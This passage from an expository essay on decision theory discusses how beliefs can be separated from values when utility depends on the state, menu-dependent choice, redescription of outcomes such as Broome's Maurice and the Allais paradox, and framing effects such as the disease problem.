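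Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli adapts in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Suppose that a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and that an agent is indifferent between winning $10 if it is worth one and winning $10 if it is worth two. An observer who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to the agent in both cases infers that the agent thinks them equally likely.

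The same agent can also be offered bets in euros. If the rate is two dollars per euro, €10 is worth $20, so the agent would rather win €10 in that event than in the other. If its utility is proportional to money, it finds €20 at the first rate just as good as €10 at the second. An observer who assumes that a *euro* is equally valuable in both events infers probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The two observers agree about every choice the agent makes but disagree about what it believes, only because they measure its winnings in different currencies. Choosing the currency with stable prices would just move the assumption to the goods that money buys, which would have to be equally valuable to the agent in both events.

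Before Savage, Frank Ramsey tried to solve the same problem by starting from an *ethically neutral* event, one that the agent does not care about in itself. Baccelli argues that this does not help. If "neutral" means that the agent is equally willing to bet on either side, the event in the dollar bets is neutral, but its probability could still be 1/3. If it means that the event makes no difference to what the agent values, the observer has assumed what the bets were supposed to establish.

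This result applies to the woman with the phone. Suppose that her credence in a pandemic was 0.9 when she shared her data and 0.1 when she refused, with the same table of utilities both times. Then only her beliefs changed. But her choices fit equally well with a change only in her values. On that account, her credence in a pandemic was always 0.5, but everything at stake in a pandemic, relative to normal times, mattered nine times as much to her as it does in the table when she shared her data, and one ninth as much when she refused.

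Few people would accept the second account if they knew that she had read the infection figures in between. That she read them is a good reason to reject the account, but it is evidence about what she learned, not what she chose. A mentalist who admits only choices as evidence therefore cannot tell whether her reversal came from her beliefs or her values.

Some theorists do not try to separate an agent's probabilities from its values. For each state and outcome, they estimate a single number that combines how likely the agent thinks the state is with how much it values the outcome there. These numbers are enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour, but they would be of little use to Mrs Smith, who wants a surgeon's opinion rather than a prediction of his bets. One could go further and suggest that the rival accounts of an agent describe the same state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit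 describe the same temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops a test for when this is so, and concludes that some accounts which yield the same preferences still differ psychologically. That seems right for Mr Smith, because if his wife asked him about her chances, his answer would depend on whether he believed they were 1/2 or 2/3.

### Illness and the value of money

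Insurance economists routinely assume that utility depends on health. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler add the examples of insurance on irreplaceable things, such as heirlooms or life itself, and crimes for which the criminal may lose his freedom. For health, the important quantity is the *marginal utility of consumption*, how much a little extra spending adds to a person's utility. Illness could reduce it, because someone confined to bed gets little out of restaurants and travel, or increase it, because paid help at home becomes more valuable. Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo investigated this effect in *What Good Is Wealth without Health?* (2013), which Baccelli cites as empirical work on insurance under state-dependent utility.

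Suppose a woman's utility from spending an amount c is ln c when she is well and k × ln c when she is ill, and an insurer sells her cover at a fair price. She does best by spending k times as much when ill as when well. If k is 0.8, she should buy less than full cover, because at the same level of spending an extra dollar adds less to her utility when she is ill. An economist who assumed that her utility function was the same in both states would think she was underinsured.

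He could also suspect that she underestimates her chance of falling ill. Suppose that she and the insurer both put that chance at 1/5. Someone who valued money equally in sickness and health, but put the chance at 1/6, would buy the same policy. This follows from the general result, with a(s) equal to 1 in health and 0.8 in illness. Multiplying her 1-to-4 odds of illness by 0.8 gives odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 1/6.

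Kenneth Arrow, who introduced state-dependent utility into the theory of insurance, knew of this difficulty. According to Karni and Schmeidler, he held that observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs, and he took care to assume that the probabilities were objective. His assumption is reasonable where there are good statistics on an illness and people roughly believe them. Baccelli notes that it is less reasonable for rare disasters, where the few available statistics are a poor guide to what the insured believe. His examples include epidemics, so the method would work worst for the woman's first decision.

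### Savage's reply to Aumann

Savage answered that Aumann had described the outcomes in too little detail. Mr Smith would receive either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, and he can value these two outcomes differently. This redescription makes utility depend on the outcome alone and removes the breaches of P3 and P4.

This account of what Mr Smith cares about is hard to fault, but it does not help to measure his beliefs. Savage's theorem requires him to rank *every* function from states to outcomes, and most of these functions now make no sense. For example, one constant option gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including those in which it has failed. If there are two states, and half the outcomes mention each, only half the outcomes are possible in each state, so three quarters of the options are contradictory. With three states and an equal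 split, 26 out of 27 are contradictory. No observer could offer Mr Smith these options, and it is unclear what he would be ranking if he tried to imagine them.

Baccelli's other objection is that the reply removes every conceivable case of state-dependent utility, including the uncontroversial ones in insurance. P3 and P4 were supposed to be conditions that an agent's preferences could violate. If an analyst writes the state into the outcome whenever preferences seem to violate them, nobody can discover a violation.

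### Agents who can influence events

Drèze looked for a solution in cases where the agent can influence the events it bets on. Economists call this *moral hazard*, after people who take less care of a house once they have insured it. Theorists usually try to exclude it because it makes bets a poor guide to an agent's beliefs. An archer offered $100 for missing a target, for example, may take the bet even if he thinks he is a good shot, because he can miss on purpose.

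But influence also provides information, as an example in Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) helps to show. Through her recommendation, a manager can set the probability that a colleague's employee is promoted anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. She recommends the employee and raises the probability to 3/4 if she holds a bet on the promotion, and lowers it to 1/4 if she holds a bet against it.

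Suppose an observer tries to redescribe her as the general result allows, multiplying the probability of promotion by b₁ and the probability of no promotion by b₂, and dividing the utilities by the same numbers. (Fix the scale by giving her best option a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0.) For an agent with a single pair of probabilities, the new ones only have to add up to 1. This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has many solutions. The manager has two pairs of probabilities, one for each kind of bet, and the same b₁ and b₂ have to work for both:

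3/4 b₁ + 1/4 b₂ = 1,

1/4 b₁ + 3/4 b₂ = 1.

The only solution is b₁ = b₂ = 1, which changes nothing, so her bets are compatible with only one account of her beliefs and values. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, following Drèze, proves the general version, which requires that the agent be able to bring about as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

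An agent that can influence an event also cares about when it learns what it has bet on. The framework Drèze used normally assumes that if a coin toss decides which of two bets the agent gets, the agent does not mind whether the toss comes before or after the event. The manager does mind, because she needs to know which bet she has before she speaks to her colleague. *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze's French paper, weakens the assumption to allow for this preference.

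The proof needs strong assumptions. Exerting influence must not in itself make the manager worse off. The value of money to her may depend on whether the employee gets promoted, but not on which bet she holds, since otherwise the original problem returns for each bet separately. Baccelli argues, in his paper on moral hazard, that influence is not enough in general to identify probabilities. The method also does not apply to Mr Smith, because he has no influence over the operation. Drèze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, accept that observable choices do not identify probabilities when agents have no influence. Drèze drew the odd-sounding conclusion that an event has a precise subjective probability only if the agent chooses that probability.

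Baccelli shows that this goes too far, at least for agents that do not maximise expected utility. An agent who cannot affect the promotion might think only that its probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If she is pessimistic, she judges each option by whichever probability in that range is worst for it. She therefore takes the probability of promotion to be 1/4 when judging bets on it and 3/4 when judging bets against it. The same two equations apply to her, so under the same assumption about how utility may vary, her choices fit only one account. This is awkward for Savage's followers, who regard maximising expected utility as the ideal of rationality, because the agents who meet that ideal are the ones whose beliefs stay hidden. Even for the pessimist, the range from 1/4 to 3/4 may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs.

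### Hypothetical preferences

Karni and Schmeidler ask the agent to rank hypothetical lotteries as well as the options it could choose. In their example, a football fan can watch a game in an open stadium or on television at home, and it may rain. If the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15 per cent chance of "stadium, rain" and an 85 per cent chance of "stadium, sun". The fan can compare this with the matching lottery for television before he hears any forecast, and may well know that he would go only if the chance of rain were below 10 per cent. Since each lottery specifies its own probabilities, his ranking reflects only how he values each outcome in each state, not how likely he thinks rain is.

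The method then combines two rankings, one of ordinary options and one of these hypothetical lotteries. Each must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. A consistency axiom also requires the agent to rank prizes, and lotteries over prizes, the same way in both rankings within any state that is not null. An observer derives numbers w(x, s) that combine belief and value from the ordinary ranking, and utilities u(x, s) from the hypothetical one. Karni and Schmeidler prove that within each state, w(x, s) equals u(x, s) multiplied by a positive factor c(s), plus a constant that does not affect choices. The agent's probability for a state is its factor divided by the sum of all the factors.

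The downhearted Mr Smith's bets show that he values a dollar paid if his wife survives as much as two dollars paid if she dies. His hypothetical rankings show that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives as if she dies. This difference in value fully explains his bets, so he must think the two events equally likely. If his hypothetical rankings had shown a dollar to be equally valuable to him in both events, the same bets would have implied that his probability of her survival was 2/3.

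Hypothetical rankings can also show how much Mr Smith values his wife's life, which his bets cannot. If $x has utility x for him when she is alive and x/2 when she is dead, he would consider $100 with her dead exactly as good as $50 with her alive, which is monstrous. But subtracting a million from all his utilities for outcomes where she dies would not change any of his bets, because no bet affects her chances of survival. It would change how he ranks hypothetical lotteries that differ in those chances.

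The method identifies the beliefs of the cautious, the ascetic and the downhearted Mr Smith, but only partly succeeds with the devastated one. An observer who learns that this Mr Smith would not care about money even in a hypothetical lottery where his wife dies will know not to infer that he thinks her death impossible, but still won't know what probability he gives it. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later generalisation of the theorem, states that the probability is unique only within the set of states where the agent prefers some prizes to others.

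The main difficulty is that many of the hypothetical comparisons do not correspond to any choice. The fan has to say whether he would rather be in the stadium when it rains or at home when the sun shines, but nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices, because an agent always chooses with one set of beliefs and never between two. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine an actual situation of this kind, but they defend the comparisons with the example of a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This changes his chances of survival, so his decision reveals a preference between lotteries with different probabilities. The example is a fair answer for travellers, but it helps less with Mr Smith, because he cannot change his wife's chances.

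In his 2015 paper, Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. His test case is an agent whose utility for an amount of money x is x in one event, −x in a second, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. He knows of no method that could recover this agent's beliefs from its choices alone. His later result about pessimists qualifies this conclusion, but only for agents that do not maximise expected utility.

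Hypothetical questions would also settle which account of the woman's reversal is right, provided that she could set aside her own opinion of how likely a pandemic was and reason from the probability in the question. Suppose someone had asked her, on both occasions, whether she would share her data if the chance of a pandemic were one half. If only her credence changed, she would have been indifferent both times, because both options in her table have an expected utility of 0.5 at that probability. If her values changed as in the rival account, she would have agreed the first time and refused the second.

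## Rankings that depend on the options available, and how finely options are described

The woman may refuse to share her phone data because she is also offered an anonymous questionnaire, even though she never fills it in. If so, she withholds her data when the menu is {share, withhold, questionnaire} but shares it when the menu is {share, withhold}. This violates *contraction consistency*, the condition that an agent who picks an option from a menu also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

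Any agent who follows a single ranking meets this condition, because the top item on a list stays at the top when someone deletes other items. Choices that violate it are called *menu-dependent*. Some look like mistakes, but others look sensible.

### Politeness and information

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) imagines a guest who is too polite to take the largest piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when the host offers a small, a medium and a large one, but the small piece when the host offers only the small and the medium. Removing the large piece, which she would never have taken, reverses her choice between the other two.

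Sen argues that nobody can tell whether such choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Taking a piece of cake doesn't assert anything that another choice could contradict, so two such choices can conflict only in relation to some aim. If the guest wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest piece, both of her choices serve that aim. Had she taken the medium piece both times, she would have satisfied contraction consistency but broken her own rule. Sen (2012) concludes in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* that the idea is bizarre.

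The condition is still useful for identifying some mistakes. A guest who cares only about the size of her piece, and chooses as the polite guest does, has made a mistake. But as Sen argues, we need to know what she cares about to call her choice a mistake.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) gives an older example. In a common version, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders chicken when the choice is chicken or steak. When he hears that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, which he dislikes, he orders steak. Suppose that steak is worth 10 to him from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one, and that chicken is worth 6 from either. If he thinks a good kitchen is as likely as a bad one, steak has an expected utility of 5, so he orders chicken. A good kitchen is more likely to serve frog's legs, so hearing about them raises his credence in a good kitchen to 0.8 and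 the expected utility of steak to 8.

In a similar example from Sen, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, describe a model by Walter Bossert that treats an option as the set of outcomes it might lead to. Before she hears about the cocaine, "going for tea" might mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in a house where they don't, and she prefers that uncertain option to staying at home. The offer of cocaine rules out the second possibility, and she prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. A single ranking of sets of outcomes therefore yields both choices.

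Removing the extra option again shows whether it changed the choice through a norm or by providing information. If the kitchen runs out of frog's legs, the diner still wants steak, because he still believes that the kitchen is good. If another guest takes the largest piece of cake, the polite guest goes back to the small one. The woman with the phone could resemble either of them, and her values are constant in both cases. If she inferred from the questionnaire that the office can manage without data on anyone's movements, she would go on refusing after the office withdrew the questionnaire. If she thinks it wrong to hand over personal data when an anonymous alternative exists, she would share her data again.

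### Attraction and compromise effects

Psychologists have found other kinds of menu-dependence that are harder to justify. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs A and B and cares only about salary and hours.

| Job | Salary | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 35 |
| B | $70,000 | 50 |
| C | $65,000 | 52 |
| D | $90,000 | 65 |

Job C is worse than B in both respects but pays more than A. If adding C makes people more likely to choose B, this is the *attraction effect*, which Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982. Job D is a serious option for someone who wants money, and adding it makes B the middle option. If people are more likely to choose B because it is in the middle, this is the *compromise effect*, which Itamar Simonson introduced in 1989.

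In *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), Simonson and Tversky stress that adding options to a menu can increase the share of people who choose one that was already there. This could not happen if everyone had a fixed ranking of the options. Anyone who picks B from A, B and C ranks B above A, and so would also pick B from A and B alone. Adding C could therefore only reduce B's share or leave it unchanged.

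Their model gives each option a value with two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, with weights that depend on the *background context*, such as the options someone has seen before. The second depends on the *local context* and comes from comparing the option with each other option on the present menu.

A simple example shows how the comparisons can reverse a choice. A's attributes are worth 6.1 points and B's 6.0. An option also earns 1 point for each rival that it beats in both respects, and half a point for each rival that it beats in only one. When A and B are the only jobs available, A scores 6.6 and B 6.5. Adding C gives A another half point and B another full point, so B now leads by 7.5 to 7.1.

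The compromise effect needs a different rule, one that penalizes large disadvantages more than proportionally. Moving from A to B, or from B to D, changes both salary and hours by one step. Suppose an option loses 0.1 for being one step worse than a rival in some respect and 0.4 for being two steps worse. Then A beats B by 6.0 to 5.9 when they are the only options. Adding D puts B ahead by 5.8 to 5.6, because A pays two steps less than D while B pays only one step less.

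Compromise can be reasonable if the woman isn't sure how much her free time matters to her. When only A and B are available, either might turn out to be one step from the best job. Once D is on offer, A could be two steps from the best, but B is still at most one, so choosing B avoids a large regret. The attraction effect is harder to defend, since she learns nothing from C about the salary or hours of A and B. She might want a choice she can justify to other people, but B being better than C is a poor reason to prefer B to A.

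We cannot tell from the choices whether she had any such reason. Dietrich and List show that both effects could occur either because an agent cares how an option compares with the other options, or because the other options merely redirect the agent's attention.

Practice removes some breaches of contraction consistency, but not all. In the experiment reported in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose repeatedly from menus of lotteries, where politeness is unlikely to explain their choices. Significantly fewer subjects breached the condition in the last round than in the first, but 101 of them (33 per cent) still did so in their last 15 decisions, making it the most persistent violation in the study. The experiment did not specifically test attraction or compromise effects, and some of these breaches may have been slips.

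### The same outcome, alone and in comparison

An agent can satisfy contraction consistency and still judge its options badly. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, imagines Chad, who must choose between his marriage and a new relationship. When he considers each by itself, he cherishes the marriage and finds the new relationship unappealing. But next to a mundane marriage the new relationship seems endearingly quirky, so he prefers it whenever he compares the two. He leaves his wife, and the new relationship loses its charm once he has no marriage to compare it with.

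Jian distinguishes this from the ways philosophers already knew a rival option can affect an evaluation. The rival may provide information, as the frog's legs do. It may change how an option relates to the others, as the largest piece of cake does, or change which features motivate the agent. In Chad's case, the rival distorts his judgement of a feature that the option has with or without it. Similarly, someone who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol may think a Jaguar qualifies only when it is next to a very cheap Kia.

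Chad's ranking can satisfy the usual axioms despite the distortion. Suppose he could also give up both women, and he ranks the new relationship first, the marriage second and being alone third. This ranking is complete and transitive, and he could follow it whichever of these options were available.

One could reply that only comparisons based on accurate judgements should guide a rational choice. But most philosophers assess rationality from the agent's own point of view, and from Chad's mistaken point of view, leaving makes sense. One could instead accept that Chad's choice was rational and point out that he still prefers the new relationship whenever he remembers his marriage. Jian answers that Chad might still pay to undo the choice, and that on a widely held view, a rational agent evaluates its situation without considering options it has lost. Jian considers neither defence adequate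 but does not rule out a better one.

The case is invented, and Jian infers that it is possible from experiments on how reference points affect judgement. If there are people like Chad, an observer could easily mistake their disappointment for a change of values. Chad would have been just as unenthusiastic about the new relationship if he had considered it on its own before he left.

### Redescribing the options

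Defenders of a single ranking reply that the polite guest is choosing between acts like "taking the largest piece" and "taking the second-largest piece", rather than between pieces of cake as such. The medium piece is the second-largest of three and the largest of two, so taking it is a different act on each menu.

Baccelli and Mongin object that redescription saves contraction consistency only vacuously, by ensuring that the condition no longer applies. This is true if the new options mention everything that the guest leaves for others. "The small piece for me, the medium one for you" is not on the menu of three pieces, because each option there also mentions the large piece. The two menus therefore share no options, and the condition compares only menus that do. But the objection seems wrong about the simpler redescription. The menu {second-largest, largest} is a subset of {smallest, second-largest,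 largest}, and the guest picks "second-largest" from both. She satisfies the condition non-vacuously, and we can predict what she will choose from four pieces.

Other redescriptions predict nothing. Dietrich and List prove that if we pair every option with its context, a single ranking can rationalise any choices whatever. Take any choice function C, however erratic. Replace each option x on a menu K with the pair (x, K), which means "x, chosen from K". Then define

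u(x, K) = 1 if x is in C(K), and u(x, K) = 0 otherwise.

The agent picks at least one option from every menu, so the highest utility on each menu is 1, and the options with that utility are exactly those the agent picks. The agent therefore maximises u. Since u is a numerical function, the ranking it represents is complete and transitive.

The proof works whatever the agent chose. The agent that picks the apple from {apple, banana, coconut} and the banana from {apple, banana} now gives a utility of 1 to "apple, from three fruits" and "banana, from two fruits", and 0 to everything else. We can always assign these numbers, but only after seeing the choices. Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how to interpret outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of choice and as a norm. Baccelli made much the same complaint about including the state in the outcome, which Savage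 had proposed to Aumann.

Dietrich and List reply that every science depends on auxiliary hypotheses. When Mercury's orbit deviated from the one Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that another planet, Vulcan, caused the deviation. A list of options is also an auxiliary hypothesis. The comparison is fair, but astronomers could test Le Verrier's hypothesis by looking for Vulcan. A redescription of the options would need some support besides the choice it was introduced to explain to be as credible.

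### Broome's answer and the case of Maurice

John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), looks for a rule about when two outcomes count as different. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle, so they violate transitivity. Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home. Staying there when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, but staying there when he could have gone to Rome would not. If we write H(R) for staying at home instead of going to Rome, and H(M) for staying at home instead of mountaineering, his ranking is

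H(R) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(M),

which contains no circle.

Anyone with circular preferences could defend them by splitting one of the options in two. No choice could refute this defence, because nobody can offer Maurice H(R) and H(M) together. Transitivity therefore forbids no pattern of actual choices unless something limits the splitting.

Broome responds by treating two outcomes as distinct exactly when a difference between them could rationally support a preference. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer H(R) to H(M), then they are two outcomes and Maurice is rational. If his only reason were that the brochure for Rome was printed in blue, H(R) and H(M) would be the same outcome and his preferences would be circular. Broome also considers counting them as two outcomes but requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them. His preferences would still be circular, since H(R)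 ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(M) ∼ H(R), where ∼ means indifference.

One objection is that both rules bring judgements of value into a theory that is supposed to be formal. Decision theorists generally claim only to say which preferences fit together. Broome calls this view moderate Humeanism in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), after David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean holds that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, so she cannot tell Maurice that the colour of a brochure is a bad reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another.

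Broome agrees that the moderate Humean cannot, and uses this against her. Unless some single preferences are irrational, Maurice can always split his options into more finely described ones, so transitivity will permit any choices he likes. The moderate Humean must therefore either accept some judgements of value or become an extreme Humean, who thinks that rationality does not constrain preferences.

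James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. On Dreier's principle, as Baccelli and Mongin report it, outcomes differ if and only if the agent in fact prefers one to the other. If Maurice minds being a coward, his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed that they were circular, they are irrational, even though a good excuse was available. The same holds for a guest who takes the smaller piece by accident, since politeness would have justified her choice but was not her reason for it.

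Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed principles. Its weakness is that applying it requires finding out whether the agent draws the distinction and cares about it. Asking would probably work with the guest, but not in more complicated cases. They also consider a weaker reading of Broome's rule, on which a difference need only allow us to attribute a preference that would make the choice rational. This avoids judgements of value, but it hardly restricts anything, because we can nearly always attribute such a preference. Another reply is that decision theory assumes a description that includes whatever matters to the agent, and need not say which descriptions are legitimate. This keeps the theory formal, but leaves Broome's question unanswered.

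Dreier's principle seems the right one for deciding whether an agent's values have changed, since that depends on what the agent cares about rather than what it ought to care about. The principle has the odd consequence that an agent that cared about each context for its own sake could choose in any way at all and never be inconsistent.

### Regret and the limits of redescription

A redescription can fail even if it matches what people say they feel. In a thought experiment by the economist Allais, an agent draws one of 100 numbered balls and wins the following amounts, in millions of francs.

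| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose P₁ over Q₁ but Q₂ over P₂. This violates Savage's postulate P2, because the two choices differ only in what happens on balls 12 to 100, where the options in each pair pay the same. A popular defence is that ball 11 leads to "nothing, with regret" under Q₁, where the agent could have had 100 million for certain, and to "nothing, without regret" under Q₂. If these are different outcomes, P2 no longer applies.

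Baccelli and Mongin reply that the redescription is incomplete. An agent prone to regret would also regret choosing P₁ if it drew one of the first ten balls and missed out on 500 million. In formal theories of regret, an agent usually compares the two options ball by ball, and these comparisons are the same in both choices. Such an agent would choose P₁ and P₂, or Q₁ and Q₂, but not Allais's pair.

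Disappointment explains the choices better than regret does, because it compares what an agent gets with what the same option would have paid on other balls. The average payment is 139 million under Q₁ and 50 million under Q₂, so winning nothing is more disappointing under Q₁. But then the value of a payment on one ball depends on the payments on the others, which P2 was meant to exclude. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that disappointment explains the choices but violates P2, and that regret, which is compatible with P2, doesn't explain them.

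The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the rule of maximising expected utility and restrict the utility function. Suppose an outcome includes both the money and the disappointment, and its utility is the value of the money minus a penalty that grows with the shortfall from the average. P2 is then as vacuous as Baccelli and Mongin say, but the theory as a whole is not, because the formula for the penalty has to fit every choice the agent makes. Schwarz concedes that models of this kind may be impractical for regret.

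Statisticians have had a similar dispute about preferences that depend on what would have happened under a different decision. For example, a doctor might consider a death worse if another treatment would have saved the patient. Gelman and Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that such preferences violate the classical axioms and can lead to absurd recommendations. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that such preferences can satisfy the axioms if each outcome lists what would have happened under every available decision. The two claims are compatible because the theorem concerns preferences over these longer descriptions.

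A redescription of the woman's options can be tested in the same way. If she ranks "sharing when an anonymous alternative exists" below withholding, she should also refuse to share with her bank or employer when they offer such an alternative and the stakes are similar. If she does share with them, the redescription fits her choices about the health office but doesn't identify what she cared about.

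## Rankings that depend on how the situation is described

If the woman refused the second time only because the wording changed from "warning your contacts" to "location tracking", her choices show a *framing effect*.

Framing effects violate *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the agent would recognise on reflection that they present the same problem. The agent should then choose alike under both, even if it never reflects. They consider this principle more basic than transitivity, and so obvious that theorists usually assume it without stating it. A ranking gives sharing the same place relative to withholding, however sharing is described.

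### The disease problem

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
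| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes, and each programme saves 200 people on average.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less the further the outcome is from that point. Suppose that saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. (This ignores the theory's adjustment of probabilities.) With the first wording, people compare the outcomes with everyone dying, so the certain programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the risky one 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. With the second, they compare the outcomes with nobody dying,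 so the certain programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the risky one 2/3 × −√600, or about −16.3, which makes the risky one better. The wording changes the reference point but not the value function, so someone who switches need not have acquired a new attitude to death or to risk.

The effect replicates, though often at a smaller size. FORRT's replication atlas lists four successful replications of *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Not all of them test the disease problem, but Otterbring and colleagues (2021) did, and they found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems of this form, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, people chose the risky option 23.8 per cent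 of the time when they read about gains and 47.5 per cent when they read about losses. The difference was 24 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study, and the risky option did not reach a majority even for losses.

Most of these experiments give each person only one wording, so they cannot show who would switch. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which everyone answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. The share choosing the programme with the certain outcome fell from 71 per cent in one version to 55 per cent in the other. Most participants gave the same answer to both versions, but about a fifth switched, and their switching needs an explanation.

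### Wording as information

People may rank the same options differently under different descriptions because they learn something from the wording. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener can infer from the phrase what happened to the glass. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants were given a full cup and an empty cup and asked to pour water from one into the other, then to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants were more likely to move the one that had been full if they had heard "half-empty".

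Speakers also reveal their opinions by how they describe things. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. Those who read about the impressive team were more likely to mention the number of successful projects than the number of failed ones. A manager who thinks better of a team with "30 successes out of 50" than of one with "20 failures out of 50" is therefore responding to evidence.

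Leong and colleagues (2017) used three groups to show that such inferences cause framing effects. People in the first group rated a basketball player more highly if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60%". The second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which implies that this player is better than most. Each person in the third group read a neutral description with both percentages, along with one estimate from the second group. They too rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". This group never saw the one-sided wording, so the beliefs it produced were enough to change the ratings.

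In a second experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they had less need to guess what was typical. But the wording of a medical problem affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that when a description carries information, the right test is whether the agent's preferences change as its new beliefs would lead one to expect, not whether they stay the same across descriptions. An agent that passes this test has the same values throughout, like the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the frog's legs.

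This defence works well for descriptions of a single thing, but nobody has yet made it work for the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem use the same wording, so it is unclear how the word "saved" could be evidence for one and against the other. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established such a link for risky choices.

The woman's case is closer to the basketball player's. She might infer from "location tracking" that the office would record everywhere she went, and from "warning your contacts" that it would only look for people she had met. If so, telling her that the officials had picked the phrase by tossing a coin should remove the effect.

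### Whether the descriptions are really equivalent

Another defence is that people understand the two versions as different problems. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people naturally take it to mean *at least* 200 will be saved, and take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400 will die. On this reading, the certain programme saves more people on average than the risky one in the first version and fewer in the second, so it makes sense to choose the certain programme in the first and the risky one in the second. Anton Kühberger had found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the description also mentioned the other 400.

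DeKay tested this on a larger scale. When both options were completely described, people chose the risky one 25.0 per cent of the time with gains and 34.9 per cent with losses. That gap of about 10 points compares with about 24 when the descriptions were incomplete, so incomplete descriptions seem to explain more than half of the effect but not all. Earlier studies that found no effect with complete descriptions typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison, so they could easily have missed a gap of this size.

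DeKay's best explanation of the remaining gap is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The certain programme therefore seems slightly better in the first version and slightly worse in the second. This may explain why people switch, but it doesn't justify switching.

Bart Geurts argues on more philosophical grounds that the two phrases differ in meaning, since it may be good that 200 people will be saved but it is hardly good that 400 people will die. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this difference matters if both phrases give the agent the same information, and they seem right. Someone choosing a programme has to decide what should happen to the 600 people, and both phrases describe the same outcome for them.

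### Agamemnon's two descriptions

According to Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, an agent can know that two descriptions fit the same outcome and still rationally value it differently under each. His main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but there is no wind, and a prophet blames the goddess Artemis. To sail, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences and one belief to him:

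1. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
2. He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.
3. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same outcome.

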